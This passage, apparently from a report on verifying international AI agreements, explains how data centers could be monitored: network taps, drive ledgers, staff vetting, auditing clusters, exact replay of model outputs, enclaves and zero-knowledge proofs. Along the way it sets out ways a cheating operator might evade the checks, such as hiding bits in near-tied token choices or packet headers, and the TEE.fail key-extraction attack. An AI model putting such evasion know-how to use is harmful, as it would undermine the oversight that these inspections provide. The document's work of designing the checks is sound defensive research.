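Here *mᵢ* is the recording of minute *i*, *rᵢ* is a long random number that prevents guessing, *H* is the hash function, and the bars join the items together. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so deleting or changing a minute's recording would alter every later fingerprint, and the inspectorate already holds the originals. The gateway should send a fingerprint every minute, even when nobody is logged in, so that the inspectorate receives 1,440 a day and cannot tell from their timing when a customer's machines had trouble.

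Guo and Tomlinson note that audits traditionally rely on snapshots of a system, but AI data centers change so often that operators need automated logs in real time, including logs of administrators' access. This logging must not slow the computing. Maintenance sessions are a small part of the traffic at such a site, so recording them completely should take far fewer resources than recording the main links.

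Cloud companies have commercial reasons to restrict the same access. Anthropic includes restricted operator access among a service provider's guarantees in a paper on keeping customers' data and model weights confidential during inference. The best-documented example is Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its rented servers. According to Amazon's public description, nobody at the company can log in to a host machine or read a customer's memory. Staff who maintain a host can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives them customer data, and the system checks their authority for each command and logs it. NCC Group, a security firm that Amazon engaged to review the design, reported finding no gaps that would compromise these claims.

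Limiting administrators to a list of commands, as Amazon's Nitro does, would help an inspectorate more than carefully recording free-form sessions. An administrator with an open login can do almost anything, and someone has to work out afterwards what it meant. A command to restart a host has one meaning, and its record exposes very little. But Amazon built Nitro to protect customers from Amazon's employees, and Amazon also writes and updates the software. If a company itself decided to break a rule, it could change the list of commands, so an inspectorate would need to check which version runs on each host and require notice of every update.

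### Removable storage and spare parts

A single 15-terabyte drive can hold fifteen copies of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. Operators need drives for ordinary reasons, such as replacing failed ones, adding capacity, or delivering data sets too large for the network. The inspectorate therefore needs to know the location of every drive, but rarely its contents.

The basic record is a ledger of serial numbers. At any time, each drive that ever entered the site should be installed, in the storeroom, awaiting disposal, destroyed, or gone with permission. The totals have to balance:

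installed + spare + awaiting disposal = opening stock + deliveries − destroyed − permitted departures

Main boards, network cards and management controllers have small memory chips that, like drives, keep data without power, so the ledger should include them. The fast memory beside an AI chip loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a removed AI chip is a much smaller risk to secrets than a removed drive. The inspectorate still has to count AI chips, because one that leaves the site could do undeclared work elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. They think states could do this immediately, and that physical access can often replace monitoring technology that doesn't exist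 yet. This is politically difficult, because a state has to let the inspectors in.

The ledger is itself sensitive because serial numbers identify suppliers, capacities and purchase dates, and a drive's location may show which customer used it. The operator can keep the full ledger on site, commit to it each day, and disclose only the totals. Servers can automatically report their drives' serial numbers, which gives the operator a daily census. Inspectors can then visit randomly chosen slots and compare each drive's label with the committed entry.

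Random checks of this kind test whether the census is broadly accurate, but they are unlikely to find a single missing drive. Checking 300 slots would probably reveal a false entry if 1% of entries were false, but if only one of the 60,000 were false, the same checks would have a 0.5% chance of finding it. Since one drive can hold an entire model, the site needs to check every person and package that leaves.

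#### The portal

Thiergart and colleagues propose a vestibule with two interlocking doors at every entrance and exit of the protected zone. People would prove their identity in several ways, and sensors would detect a second person slipping through. Monitoring also requires checks for storage devices carried in or out. Phones and laptops can stay in lockers outside. The operator would scan tools and parcels and check any storage device against the ledger.

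The scan images could expose new hardware, and body searches are unpleasant for staff. One reasonable arrangement is for the operator's guards to search people and parcels while a camera that the inspectorate trusts records whether they did so. The images stay on site, and the inspectorate receives counts of the people and devices that passed in each direction. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centers, and that the IAEA uses cameras that reveal tampering and that inspectors can check on site. They rank cameras among the supplementary mechanisms, which could not achieve any of their four verification goals alone. That ranking seems fair, because a camera can show that a technician opened the right server but not what was on the drive.

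#### Erasing and destroying drives

NIST's guide to erasing storage, Special Publication 800-88, distinguishes three levels of erasure. *Clearing* a drive overwrites the places that ordinary commands can reach, which prevents recovery with simple tools. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even for a laboratory. *Destroying* it does the same and also leaves the drive unusable. The current version, revision 2 (September 2025), also explains how an organization should document the work, including on a certificate that identifies the drive and the method.

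A failed drive may no longer accept commands, so the operator often can't erase it. If the operator encrypted everything on the drive and kept the key elsewhere, destroying every copy of the key is enough. Otherwise the operator has to destroy the drive itself. Manufacturers often want faulty parts back under warranty, but they also sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives. A monitored site would probably need such a contract.

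Erasing data protects customers but also removes evidence, so the operator and the inspectorate have to agree on the order of steps. The operator first records the failed drive in the ledger and locks it away, and destroys it only after the period for questions has passed.

#### Verified wiping

Sometimes an inspectorate needs proof that a machine holds nothing, for instance before the machine moves to another owner or a new drive enters a pod. The operator's own certificate is weak evidence. Cankaya's test for hidden contents, which fills the memory with random data and requests pieces of it at short notice, can also provide this proof. Technicians would first disconnect the machine from all others so that it cannot use their memory. A few hundred requests would probably expose a machine that kept back even 1% of its memory.

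The test also discloses unusually little, because the device reads back only the noise it supplied. The inspectorate learns the size of the memory and whether the machine passed.

Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole pod's volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, would take tens of minutes, and that wiping its drives would take hours. These estimates depend heavily on where the random data used for wiping come from. If each chip in the invented facility has 80 gigabytes of memory, the chips in one pod have 24 terabytes. Sending that much random data over the pod's 5-gigabit link would take nearly 11 hours. To finish in half an hour, the test device would need a connection of about 107 gigabits per second, or the pod would have to generate the data itself. In that case, generating the data must be slow enough that the pod cannot regenerate them within the deadline instead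 of storing them.

The timing is difficult too. Reading from a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, and fetching data from a neighboring server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Cankaya thinks a well-tuned system could measure this difference, but to his knowledge nobody has yet demonstrated it between two servers over a network. Unplugging the machine avoids the problem but adds downtime. Flash drives also keep some capacity in reserve to replace worn-out cells. Ordinary write commands don't reach this reserve, so a drive can pass the test and still hold old data there, which Cankaya lists as an open question. It is therefore better to destroy a drive that has held secrets than to wipe and sell it. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments on wiping for AI verification, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work.

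### The day-12 drive replacement

A log of the drive replacement in the invented example has to account for the drive without revealing which pods the government customer rents. It could look like this:

| Time | Event | The inspectorate sees | Sealed on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | A drive reports a fault | Ticket number, "drive fault" | Pod, server, slot, error messages, customer |
| 09:40 | A manager approves the repair | The approval and a two-hour limit on access | The manager's name |
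| 10:05 | A technician and an escort pass the portal | Two authorized people in, no undeclared devices | Names, badge data, scans, footage |
| 10:15 | The storeroom issues a spare | One spare fewer in stock | Serial number, maker, capacity |
| 10:20 | A test device fills the spare with random data | "Pass" at 11:30 | Raw responses, speed |
| 11:40 | The technician swaps the drives | One drive in, one out, "ledger matches" | Both serial numbers, slot, footage |
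| 11:45 | The failed drive goes into a sealed bag | Number on the seal | Serial number, photographs |
| 12:00 | The bag goes into a locked cabinet and both people leave | Two people out, no storage devices out | Scans, footage |
| Later | The operator destroys the drive | Date, method, "seal intact", "serial number matches" | Certificate with names and serial number |

The inspectorate receives fingerprints of the sealed fields the same day, so it can choose this ticket weeks later and have the fields checked inside the building. In the meantime, it does not learn which pod was involved.

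Small details can still identify the government customer. If only technicians with a security clearance may repair its machines, and the approved list shows who has one, an entry record reveals which repairs were for the government. The list should therefore show only that a person is authorized. Exact times are also risky because a foreign intelligence service could match them with other information. The inspectorate could manage with the date and length of the visit.

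The log accounts for the drive but not its contents. If the inspectorate has reason to ask about the contents, someone has to read the drive on site, and a broken drive may be unreadable. The record of what entered and left the pod over the network would then be the best remaining evidence. If the operator shreds a failed drive the same afternoon, as it usually does, nobody can try to read it.

### Staff and contractors

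Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves and of the devices they handle inside. A monitored data center needs this because the people who work there can reach its instruments, though it would be excessive in most industries. Someone servicing a rack could also disturb a network tap by accident, and the monitoring record helps distinguish an accident from an attempt to cheat.

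Thiergart and colleagues describe the strictest regime. They sort staff into five levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Someone from the highest level must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and staff at the second-highest level, and the operator logs all their activities. Operations on the most sensitive models need approval from two people, at least one of them from the highest level. NIST's guidance on such approvals suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

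Working in pairs protects an operator from one disloyal employee, but it offers an inspectorate much less protection, because an operator that wanted to cheat could choose two loyal employees. In the draft standard, the operator's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility, which is appropriate for a company guarding against spies but not for one under suspicion. An inspectorate would have to add someone or something it trusts, such as its own camera or a guard chosen by both sides. Cankaya suggests vetted guards of diverse backgrounds as one option.

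Vetting has a similar limit. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough to stop a capable state, or whether governments must help. A government can search records that a company cannot. But in an agreement between states, the government vetting the staff is also the one suspected of cheating, so its vetting might select for people who are loyal to it.

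A site can also reduce the problem by admitting fewer people. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for facilities that run trained models under the threat of attack by the most advanced states. The design combines restricted physical access with limited connectivity and fixed software. RAND considers the technology available today but accepts that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, so it recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) makes similar choices for a data center under the same kind of threat, with a minimal presence on site, restricted physical inputs, and tolerance for delays and interruptions.

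Tolerating interruptions makes the other two choices easier, because a site that can wait for repairs needs fewer visits. If the invented facility replaced its failed drives once a month, technicians would enter 12 times a year instead of almost every day, and would change about 50 drives on each visit. On average, 25 drives would be waiting for replacement. Even if each one stopped a whole server, only about 0.3% of the servers would be idle. Other parts also fail, and some failures need prompt repair. Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed machine can start a chain of problems that halts a training run lasting several weeks. Monthly visits would therefore be more suitable for a site that only runs models than for one that trains them.

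#### The privacy of staff

Entry records show when people work, how long their breaks are and whom they work with. Programs against insider threats use more personal information. NIST's guidance recommends using personnel records because problems such as conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes. It also warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to take part. Employees did not sign the treaty or apply for the license that makes this monitoring necessary. A list of data center technicians would also help a foreign intelligence service find people to recruit or threaten.

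The inspectorate rarely needs names, so it can receive a code for each person while the operator keeps the real identities in the sealed record. If the code stays the same for months, the inspectorate can notice that one technician is present at every unexplained fault, but it can also learn that person's habits and perhaps work out who it is. Changing the codes every day gives staff more privacy, but then someone has to look for such patterns inside the facility. Daily codes seem the better default, as long as the inspectorate can ask for an on-site check across a longer period. Cameras should cover racks, storerooms and portals but not break rooms, and they don't need microphones. The rules on raw records should determine how long the footage is kept.

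### Inspectors

Inspectors may also carry secrets out, because they need to see how the boundary works and will remember what they saw. The fear that they will spy is well founded. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Later that year, the UN replaced the inspectorate, which had many staff on loan from governments, with one that employed its inspectors directly.

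Cankaya allows the operator to require that every team consist of people with diverse backgrounds who watch each other. A mixed team makes it harder for one government to give secret instructions to all its members. It can also slow the work, and an inspector from a small country may know little about AI hardware. Baker and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in choosing who runs the inspections. An operator may trust a neutral third party more readily, but it could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As one compromise, they propose a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

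The Chemical Weapons Convention already has rules for several of these problems. A state receives the names of proposed inspectors in advance and can refuse any of them, but after receiving notice of an inspection, it can't have a designated inspector removed from the team. This lets it exclude a particular person but not delay an inspection by objecting to the team. Staff of the treaty's inspectorate sign individual secrecy agreements that last through their employment and for five years afterwards. Five years would probably be long enough for most AI secrets, which lose their value quickly, but perhaps not for the layout of a building.

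A signed confidentiality agreement will not stop a professional spy, so inspections also need physical limits. Inspectors can pass through the same portal as everyone else and leave phones and notebooks outside. They can use instruments that never leave the facility, and the operator can send an escort with them. If the agreed output of a visit is a short form with fixed answers, the operator can read it before it leaves the facility. Inspectors can still remember what they saw, such as the number of racks.

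### Interviews and protected whistleblowing

An interview can reveal what no instrument recorded, such as an unlisted port, an order to mislabel a drive, or a room that inspectors never entered. Baker and colleagues list maintenance and security staff among the people likely to know about an undeclared data center. They distinguish interviews, in which an employee may reveal a violation by accident, from whistleblowing, which is deliberate.

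Whistleblowers are difficult to protect in a state that wants to hide something, because it may watch its employees or control their computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose in-person visits to a building that the inspectorate has secured. The operator would have to send relevant staff there regularly, and every visit would last equally long so that the operator couldn't identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed.

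An employee might not know enough to recognize a violation, so the visits could include comparing the operator's declarations with what the employee has seen. The operator would load its declarations onto one computer, and the inspectorate could take a digital fingerprint of the files to check that they match the declarations it received elsewhere. The employee would read the parts about their own work while representatives of both sides stood in the room, unable to see the screen. A technician who had spent March repairing servers in a hall declared empty could then say so, and the inspectorate would not have to read the whole document.

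Both sides would agree in advance on the interview questions and on what a protected report may contain. A report could describe a violation and where to look for it, but could not include models, data or code. Employees could also tell the operator if an interviewer pressed them for trade secrets, which would provide a check on the inspectors. Rewards might encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information helps it collect. Since rewards also encourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

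Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims, and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, saying that much depends on the number of accomplices, and simple arithmetic supports this view. If each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 64% with 50 such people and about 10% with five. People chosen for their loyalty would presumably be even less likely to report.

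Staff numbers might also fall for innocent reasons. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, but they warn that automation could reduce the workforce on such projects. A data center with minimal staff would give inspectors fewer entries to check and fewer people who might carry something out, but also fewer witnesses.

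## Checking evidence without handing it over

Inspectors need a way to check sealed records that they are not allowed to read. Nuclear arms inspectors faced the same problem with warheads. Radiation measurements can confirm that a warhead is real, but they also reveal details of its design. Researchers developed the *information barrier*, a device that measures a warhead, analyzes the reading internally and shows inspectors only "pass" or "fail".

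### Why a sealed box was not enough

Cankaya cites two American systems as precedents for AI. CIVET ran jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect. TRIS used custom hardware for a single operation, the analysis of a compressed radiation spectrum.

Each side still has to trust such a device. The warhead's owner fears that it stores or transmits the full reading, and the inspectors fear that a hidden switch makes it show "pass" for scrap metal. Whichever side builds the device, the other has reason to doubt it. Taking it apart helps only if doing so would reveal tampering, which it might not with modern chips. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing only the pattern of dopants, the trace impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. This adds no parts and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

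According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Researchers at Princeton University built an experimental information barrier around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, because nobody at that time could have planted a trick in it for a warhead inspection decades later. But checking a large AI model means running it again, which in practice takes modern hardware. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, compared with a few thousand in the 6502.

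In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed an early method for verifying AI training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data, code and intermediate weights. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and have short stretches of the training repeated, to check that the declared run produced those weights. The evidence would be a repeatable computation instead of the warhead's radiation reading. But both sides would still have to trust the chips' built-in software and the computers that repeated the work.

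### One request, from the cable to the archive

Cankaya's 2026 draft aims to avoid any digital device that both sides must trust. The only parts both must accept are simple optical ones, mainly fiber splitters. The simplest kind is two glass strands fused together, so that light entering one continues into both. A splitter has no logic in which someone could hide malicious functions, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

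Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, and one of the invented facility's pods answers. The request enters over the pod's main link, and the answer leaves over the same link, about a word at a time. Both pass through a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 of them to capture and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt.

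The tap in Cankaya's design only groups packets, computes a fingerprint of each group and sends out the fingerprints. It doesn't separate the contract from the logins and file transfers around it. Ideally its functions are fixed in the circuit, so an attacker has no software to change. It sends no timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide a message in their last digits. Instead, the operator and the inspectorate each record when a fingerprint arrives.

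A splitter gives the operator and the inspectorate the same stream of fingerprints. The operator has its own copy of the traffic, so it can recompute every fingerprint and notice if the tap sends anything else. A malicious tap might still signal through the timing or color of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at regular or random intervals. The operator could change the fingerprints during this step, so another splitter returns a copy to the tap, which compares it with what it sent.

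The operator keeps the plaintext and writes a *manifest*, a list of which fingerprints belong to which piece of work. One entry might link a range of fingerprints to the answer to one customer's request. The inspectorate doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the later check will test it.

#### Cleaning the traffic

The operator might also try to smuggle information past the tap. The sender can freely choose some values in a network packet's header, such as the number from which a connection starts counting. A secret job could encode its results in these values. In their April 2026 paper, Cankaya and colleagues specify a gateway that overwrites such values with random ones before the packet leaves.

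Whoever chooses the random numbers could use them as a code, so the two sides choose them together. The operator's device picks a number *a* and the inspectorate's device picks *b*. Each sends a commitment to its number before either reveals it. They can then combine the numbers bit by bit:

$$r = a \oplus b$$

Each bit of *r* is 1 if the corresponding bits of *a* and *b* differ, and 0 if they are the same. Neither device could adjust its choice after seeing the other's, so *r* is random if at least one of them chose its number at random.

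In the layout that Cankaya and colleagues illustrate, traffic from outside is decrypted before it reaches the gateway, so the gateway handles readable traffic. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, it has to store the keys with the records. A single 100-gigabit link carries millions of packets a second, and the gateway must process them all with little delay. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

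The gateway cannot clean the content of the packets without changing what customers receive. For instance, an outgoing status report might contain exact chip temperatures or fan speeds, which nobody could recompute later. Cankaya and colleagues want rules to limit such data. That seems right, but someone has to go through everything a data center normally reports about itself and decide what is necessary.

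### The auditing environment

Some weeks later, the inspectorate draws its random sample, which includes the fingerprints from the contract request. It sends the challenge over a one-way link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other. The operator can watch the line for any signal in the wrong direction. The operator then supplies the plaintext, the manifest entries and the technical settings of the original run.

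These records go to the *auditing environment*, an isolated set of computers inside the operator's own facility. Cankaya recommends at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. They should have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that one flaw does not affect all of them. Splitters send each cluster the same inputs.

Each cluster recomputes the fingerprints and reassembles the request and its answer. It reruns the declared model on the request and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks whether the work followed the rule, for example whether the model was on an approved list. If all three clusters reach the same verdict, it leaves the room and both parties receive identical copies. By default the verdict contains very little, perhaps only the fingerprints that were checked.

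Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, and neither side can be sure that these haven't been tampered with. Cankaya proposes that each party pair a fast chip with a much simpler computer that it trusts. The simple computer gives the fast chip the customer's request but withholds the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't just repeat it. The simple computer then compares the two answers itself. TrustGuard, an academic design in which a small "sentry" checks a complicated processor's work before any output leaves, is a partial precedent. The prototype sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that formally proving it correct may be feasible.

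Requiring the clusters to agree protects both sides. The inspectorate's cluster cannot release a secret unless the operator's cluster outputs the same thing, and the operator's cluster cannot force a false "pass". But any party can block a result by making its cluster disagree. A deliberate fault can also signal one bit to the inspectorate, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

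Like the tap, the inspectorate's cluster handles confidential data in readable form, including model weights and customer records. But it is also programmable, which gives an attacker more ways to make it leak. Cankaya thinks that even a few bits leaking from the cluster's room could matter, whereas at the main servers it is enough to keep leaks too slow for useful work. The room may need only three racks, so the operator can guard it much more strictly than a whole data center.

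#### When a check stops early

If a challenged record is missing or does not match its fingerprint, Cankaya counts it as an outright failure by the operator, because the tap computed the fingerprint from real traffic and the operator was responsible for keeping the record. Records lost to a broken drive would also count as failures, so an operator that loses a drive or two every day would need backup copies.

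If the record matches its fingerprint but the re-run produces a different answer, the operator may have declared the wrong settings or lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault. The mismatch warrants an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the operator lied.

The three clusters may also disagree with one another, in which case no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement should be investigated. The disagreement is weak evidence against the operator, because all three clusters received the same inputs and the most likely explanation is a fault in the auditing equipment or an attack on it.

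#### What is still missing

Nobody has built this system. Cankaya published the design as a working draft and asked readers to find its mistakes. Taps and splitters are on sale, and aircraft have long used redundant computers that compare their outputs. But the design probably also needs a gateway with its cleaning rules wired into the circuit, and nobody has built one yet. Cankaya also hasn't settled how to supply the auditing room with power securely or where to put the inspectorate's end of the link. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%, but nobody can measure the cost until a working system exists.

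### Making a computation repeatable

The auditing environment depends on an honest re-run giving the same answer as the original, but AI systems often give a different one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt 1,000 times on a 235-billion-parameter model. The model gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next word.

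The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101$$

On the left, each 0.4 disappears in rounding. On the right, the two small numbers are added first, and their sum of 0.8 is enough to change the result. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how many requests the chip is processing together (the batch size). The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two candidates for the next word in an answer are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all the words after it may change too.

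Honest operators will fail if inspectors insist on exact matches, but a cheater can exploit any small differences that inspectors accept. The cheater might encode a message in the choice between nearly tied words, or slip undeclared requests into a batch and blame the altered numbers on rounding.

#### Exact replay

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. He got identical results whenever he kept the hardware model, software and other settings the same, even when the chips belonged to different cloud companies. The only true randomness came from operations in which parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. In his tests, this happened only in certain software for models with compressed weights.

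An operator that avoids such operations would need to record the following for each run:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size normally changes during operation, which adds one whole number to the record for each step. The inspectorate doesn't need identical chips to repeat the work. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by comparing intermediate results with those from real chips. In an attention block, one of the two main parts of each layer, none of 71 million values differed for a text of 4,000 tokens. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that models process.)

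The program did not always reproduce the chip's results exactly. On the H100, 37.9% of the values in one step differed for a text of 100 tokens, because Nvidia's standard library had switched to proprietary code that the program did not imitate. The difference disappeared at 250 tokens. On another chip, the L40, the library added numbers in a different order than the program assumed, and up to 71% of the values in one step differed for a text of 256 tokens. The errors were usually in the last one or two binary digits, but an exact check would still fail. Inspectors would therefore need a catalog of the methods each library uses, and Cankaya has begun to compile one.

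The computing required looks manageable for short requests. Cankaya's main example is a daily sample of 3,200 requests with 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three high-end server processors, and he would multiply this by at least ten to allow for the work of imitating the rounding. He concludes that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough. That fits his main example, but his largest one has ten times as many requests with 100,000 tokens each, and would take a few thousand processors with the same allowance.

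The claim that batch size is the only changing number to record is probably too optimistic. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system for repeatable inference and reports tests that varied batch size, how software splits long prompts, and how it reuses earlier work. Two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, gave mismatched results even in modes meant to make them repeatable, while the Vosti system passed all 5,488 exact comparisons across seven models. Cankaya does add that operators must record the length and stage of each request if they mix reading prompts and writing answers in one batch. An operator using ordinary software would likely need an even fuller log, covering every choice that can change the order of additions.

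Operators could instead use software that gives the same result for any batch size. Such software used to slow computing considerably. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that improvements by the SGLang team cut the loss to 34.35%. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20% for the early work, so the figure evidently depends on the test. The Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 models.

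But with such software, inspectors can no longer tell from the rounding how many requests ran together. Cankaya suggests that a rule could require software whose results do depend on batch size, so that hidden requests would leave a trace. In his own tests, however, batch size made no difference to the results when models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, even with ordinary software. The re-run would therefore not detect an undeclared request in such a batch.

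A larger gap is that Cankaya's program imitates only models that use all their weights for every token, while most leading models are "mixtures of experts" that use only some. He expects the method to carry over and found that repeated runs of such models gave identical results, but he has not yet built the extension. Another gap is that he tested only inference. Training involves extra calculations that often use the racing additions, although developers have repeatable alternatives and some already prefer them.

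Training is also harder to tap, because chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data inside the boundary. The design is therefore better at confirming that a site does inference than at reconstructing a large training run. Confirming inference still helps check compliance with a rule on training, because it reduces the chip time left unexplained.

#### Replay with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact replay will often be impossible, so they test whether the differences between the original run and the re-run are larger than rounding would explain. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a re-run with different random numbers would be useless. Their main method, Token-DiFR, therefore has the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers.

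For each possible token *i*, the model computes a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting *T* that controls how varied the answers are, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker repeats this and calculates how far the provider's token falls short:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i, \qquad \delta = z_{\text{expected}} - z_{\text{claimed}}$$

If the checker chooses the same token as the one claimed, δ is zero. If rounding changed the outcome of a near tie, δ is small. A large δ means the claimed token was far from being the checker's choice. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares that average with the average from honest runs. It can process a finished answer all at once, often at three to five times the throughput of generating it.

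More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from a version with weights compressed to 4 bits after at most 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test could reliably detect a small change in *T* after a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched, but not when the checker pooled honest runs from different hardware.

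A second method, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. The provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state, and the checker compares it with one it computes itself. However, a match shows only that the internal state is consistent with the text. A provider could write any text, run the proper model over it afterwards and pass the test.

DiFR works with today's software and suits a customer who suspects a provider of serving a cheaper model. It is less suitable between rival states, because the differences it tolerates leave room for a hidden message. Suppose a cheater could hide one bit in each of 2% of its output tokens. The 200,000-chip fleet in Cankaya's earlier example answers 17 billion requests a day. At 600 tokens per answer, the cheater could send out about 25 gigabytes a day, enough to leak the one-terabyte model in about 40 days.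 This is a rough upper estimate, but it explains why Cankaya wants exact replay.

### Other ways to check

A *secure enclave* or a *zero-knowledge proof* could replace the auditing environment. A secure enclave is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and provides evidence of which code it runs. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. A related proposal, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, would build the monitoring into or around the AI chips.

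| Method | What each side has to trust | Main cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing environment | Its own computers, the optical parts and the guarding of the room | Three small clusters per site | A draft design |
| Secure enclave | The chip's maker and the physical security of the machine | Suitable chips; usually little extra computing | On sale |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The design, factory and enclosure of a new security processor | New or modified hardware for every AI chip | A research proposal |
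| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Roughly 40 to 90 times the original computing, for each request checked | Research prototypes |

#### Secure enclaves and security processors

In an enclave, the chip encrypts the program's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a statement that identifies the code, using a key the manufacturer built in. An operator and an inspectorate could agree on a checking program, run it in an enclave on the operator's records and receive a signed result. Cankaya describes one such proposal, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files inside an enclave and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Enclaves are also compatible with exact replay. In Cankaya's tests, an H100 gave the same results with its confidential mode on or off.

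In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that enclaves merely move trust to the chip maker's keys, software and defenses against indirect leaks. Enclaves also tie the check to particular chips and exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A domestic regulator may accept relying on the chip maker, since it can investigate that company too. China would have little reason to accept an American company's signature as proof about American data centers, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese chip maker's signature.

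The operator's control of the building makes attestations harder to trust. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a machine runs. Enclave makers largely assume that an attacker can't open the machine and work on it undisturbed, but a monitored operator can do both unless someone guards the server.

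Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described in 2025, would place a security processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could check the chip's activity against rules that the parties agree on and can later update. It could also block a forbidden job before it runs, which a network tap cannot do. But Cankaya and colleagues cite a recent survey that found no single technique can assure a buyer that a chip is free of sabotage by a highly capable adversary. New hardware also takes years to design and install, so Cankaya's choice to retrofit existing data centers seems sensible for an agreement that has to work soon. The security processor would have an advantage in the longer term if both sides could come to trust how it was made.

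#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a model with committed weights produced a certain answer, without revealing the weights. Proofs of this kind rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If the operator claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, a checker can choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

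$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than computing *AB*, and a wrong *C* almost never passes. Modern proof systems apply similar random tests to an entire model. They derive the random numbers from fingerprints of the operator's commitments, so the inspectorate doesn't have to take part while the operator prepares the proof. Random masks hide the private values that the tests would otherwise expose.

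Preparing the proof takes the most computation. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Several newer systems are much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. He estimates that his prover is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though on newer hardware.

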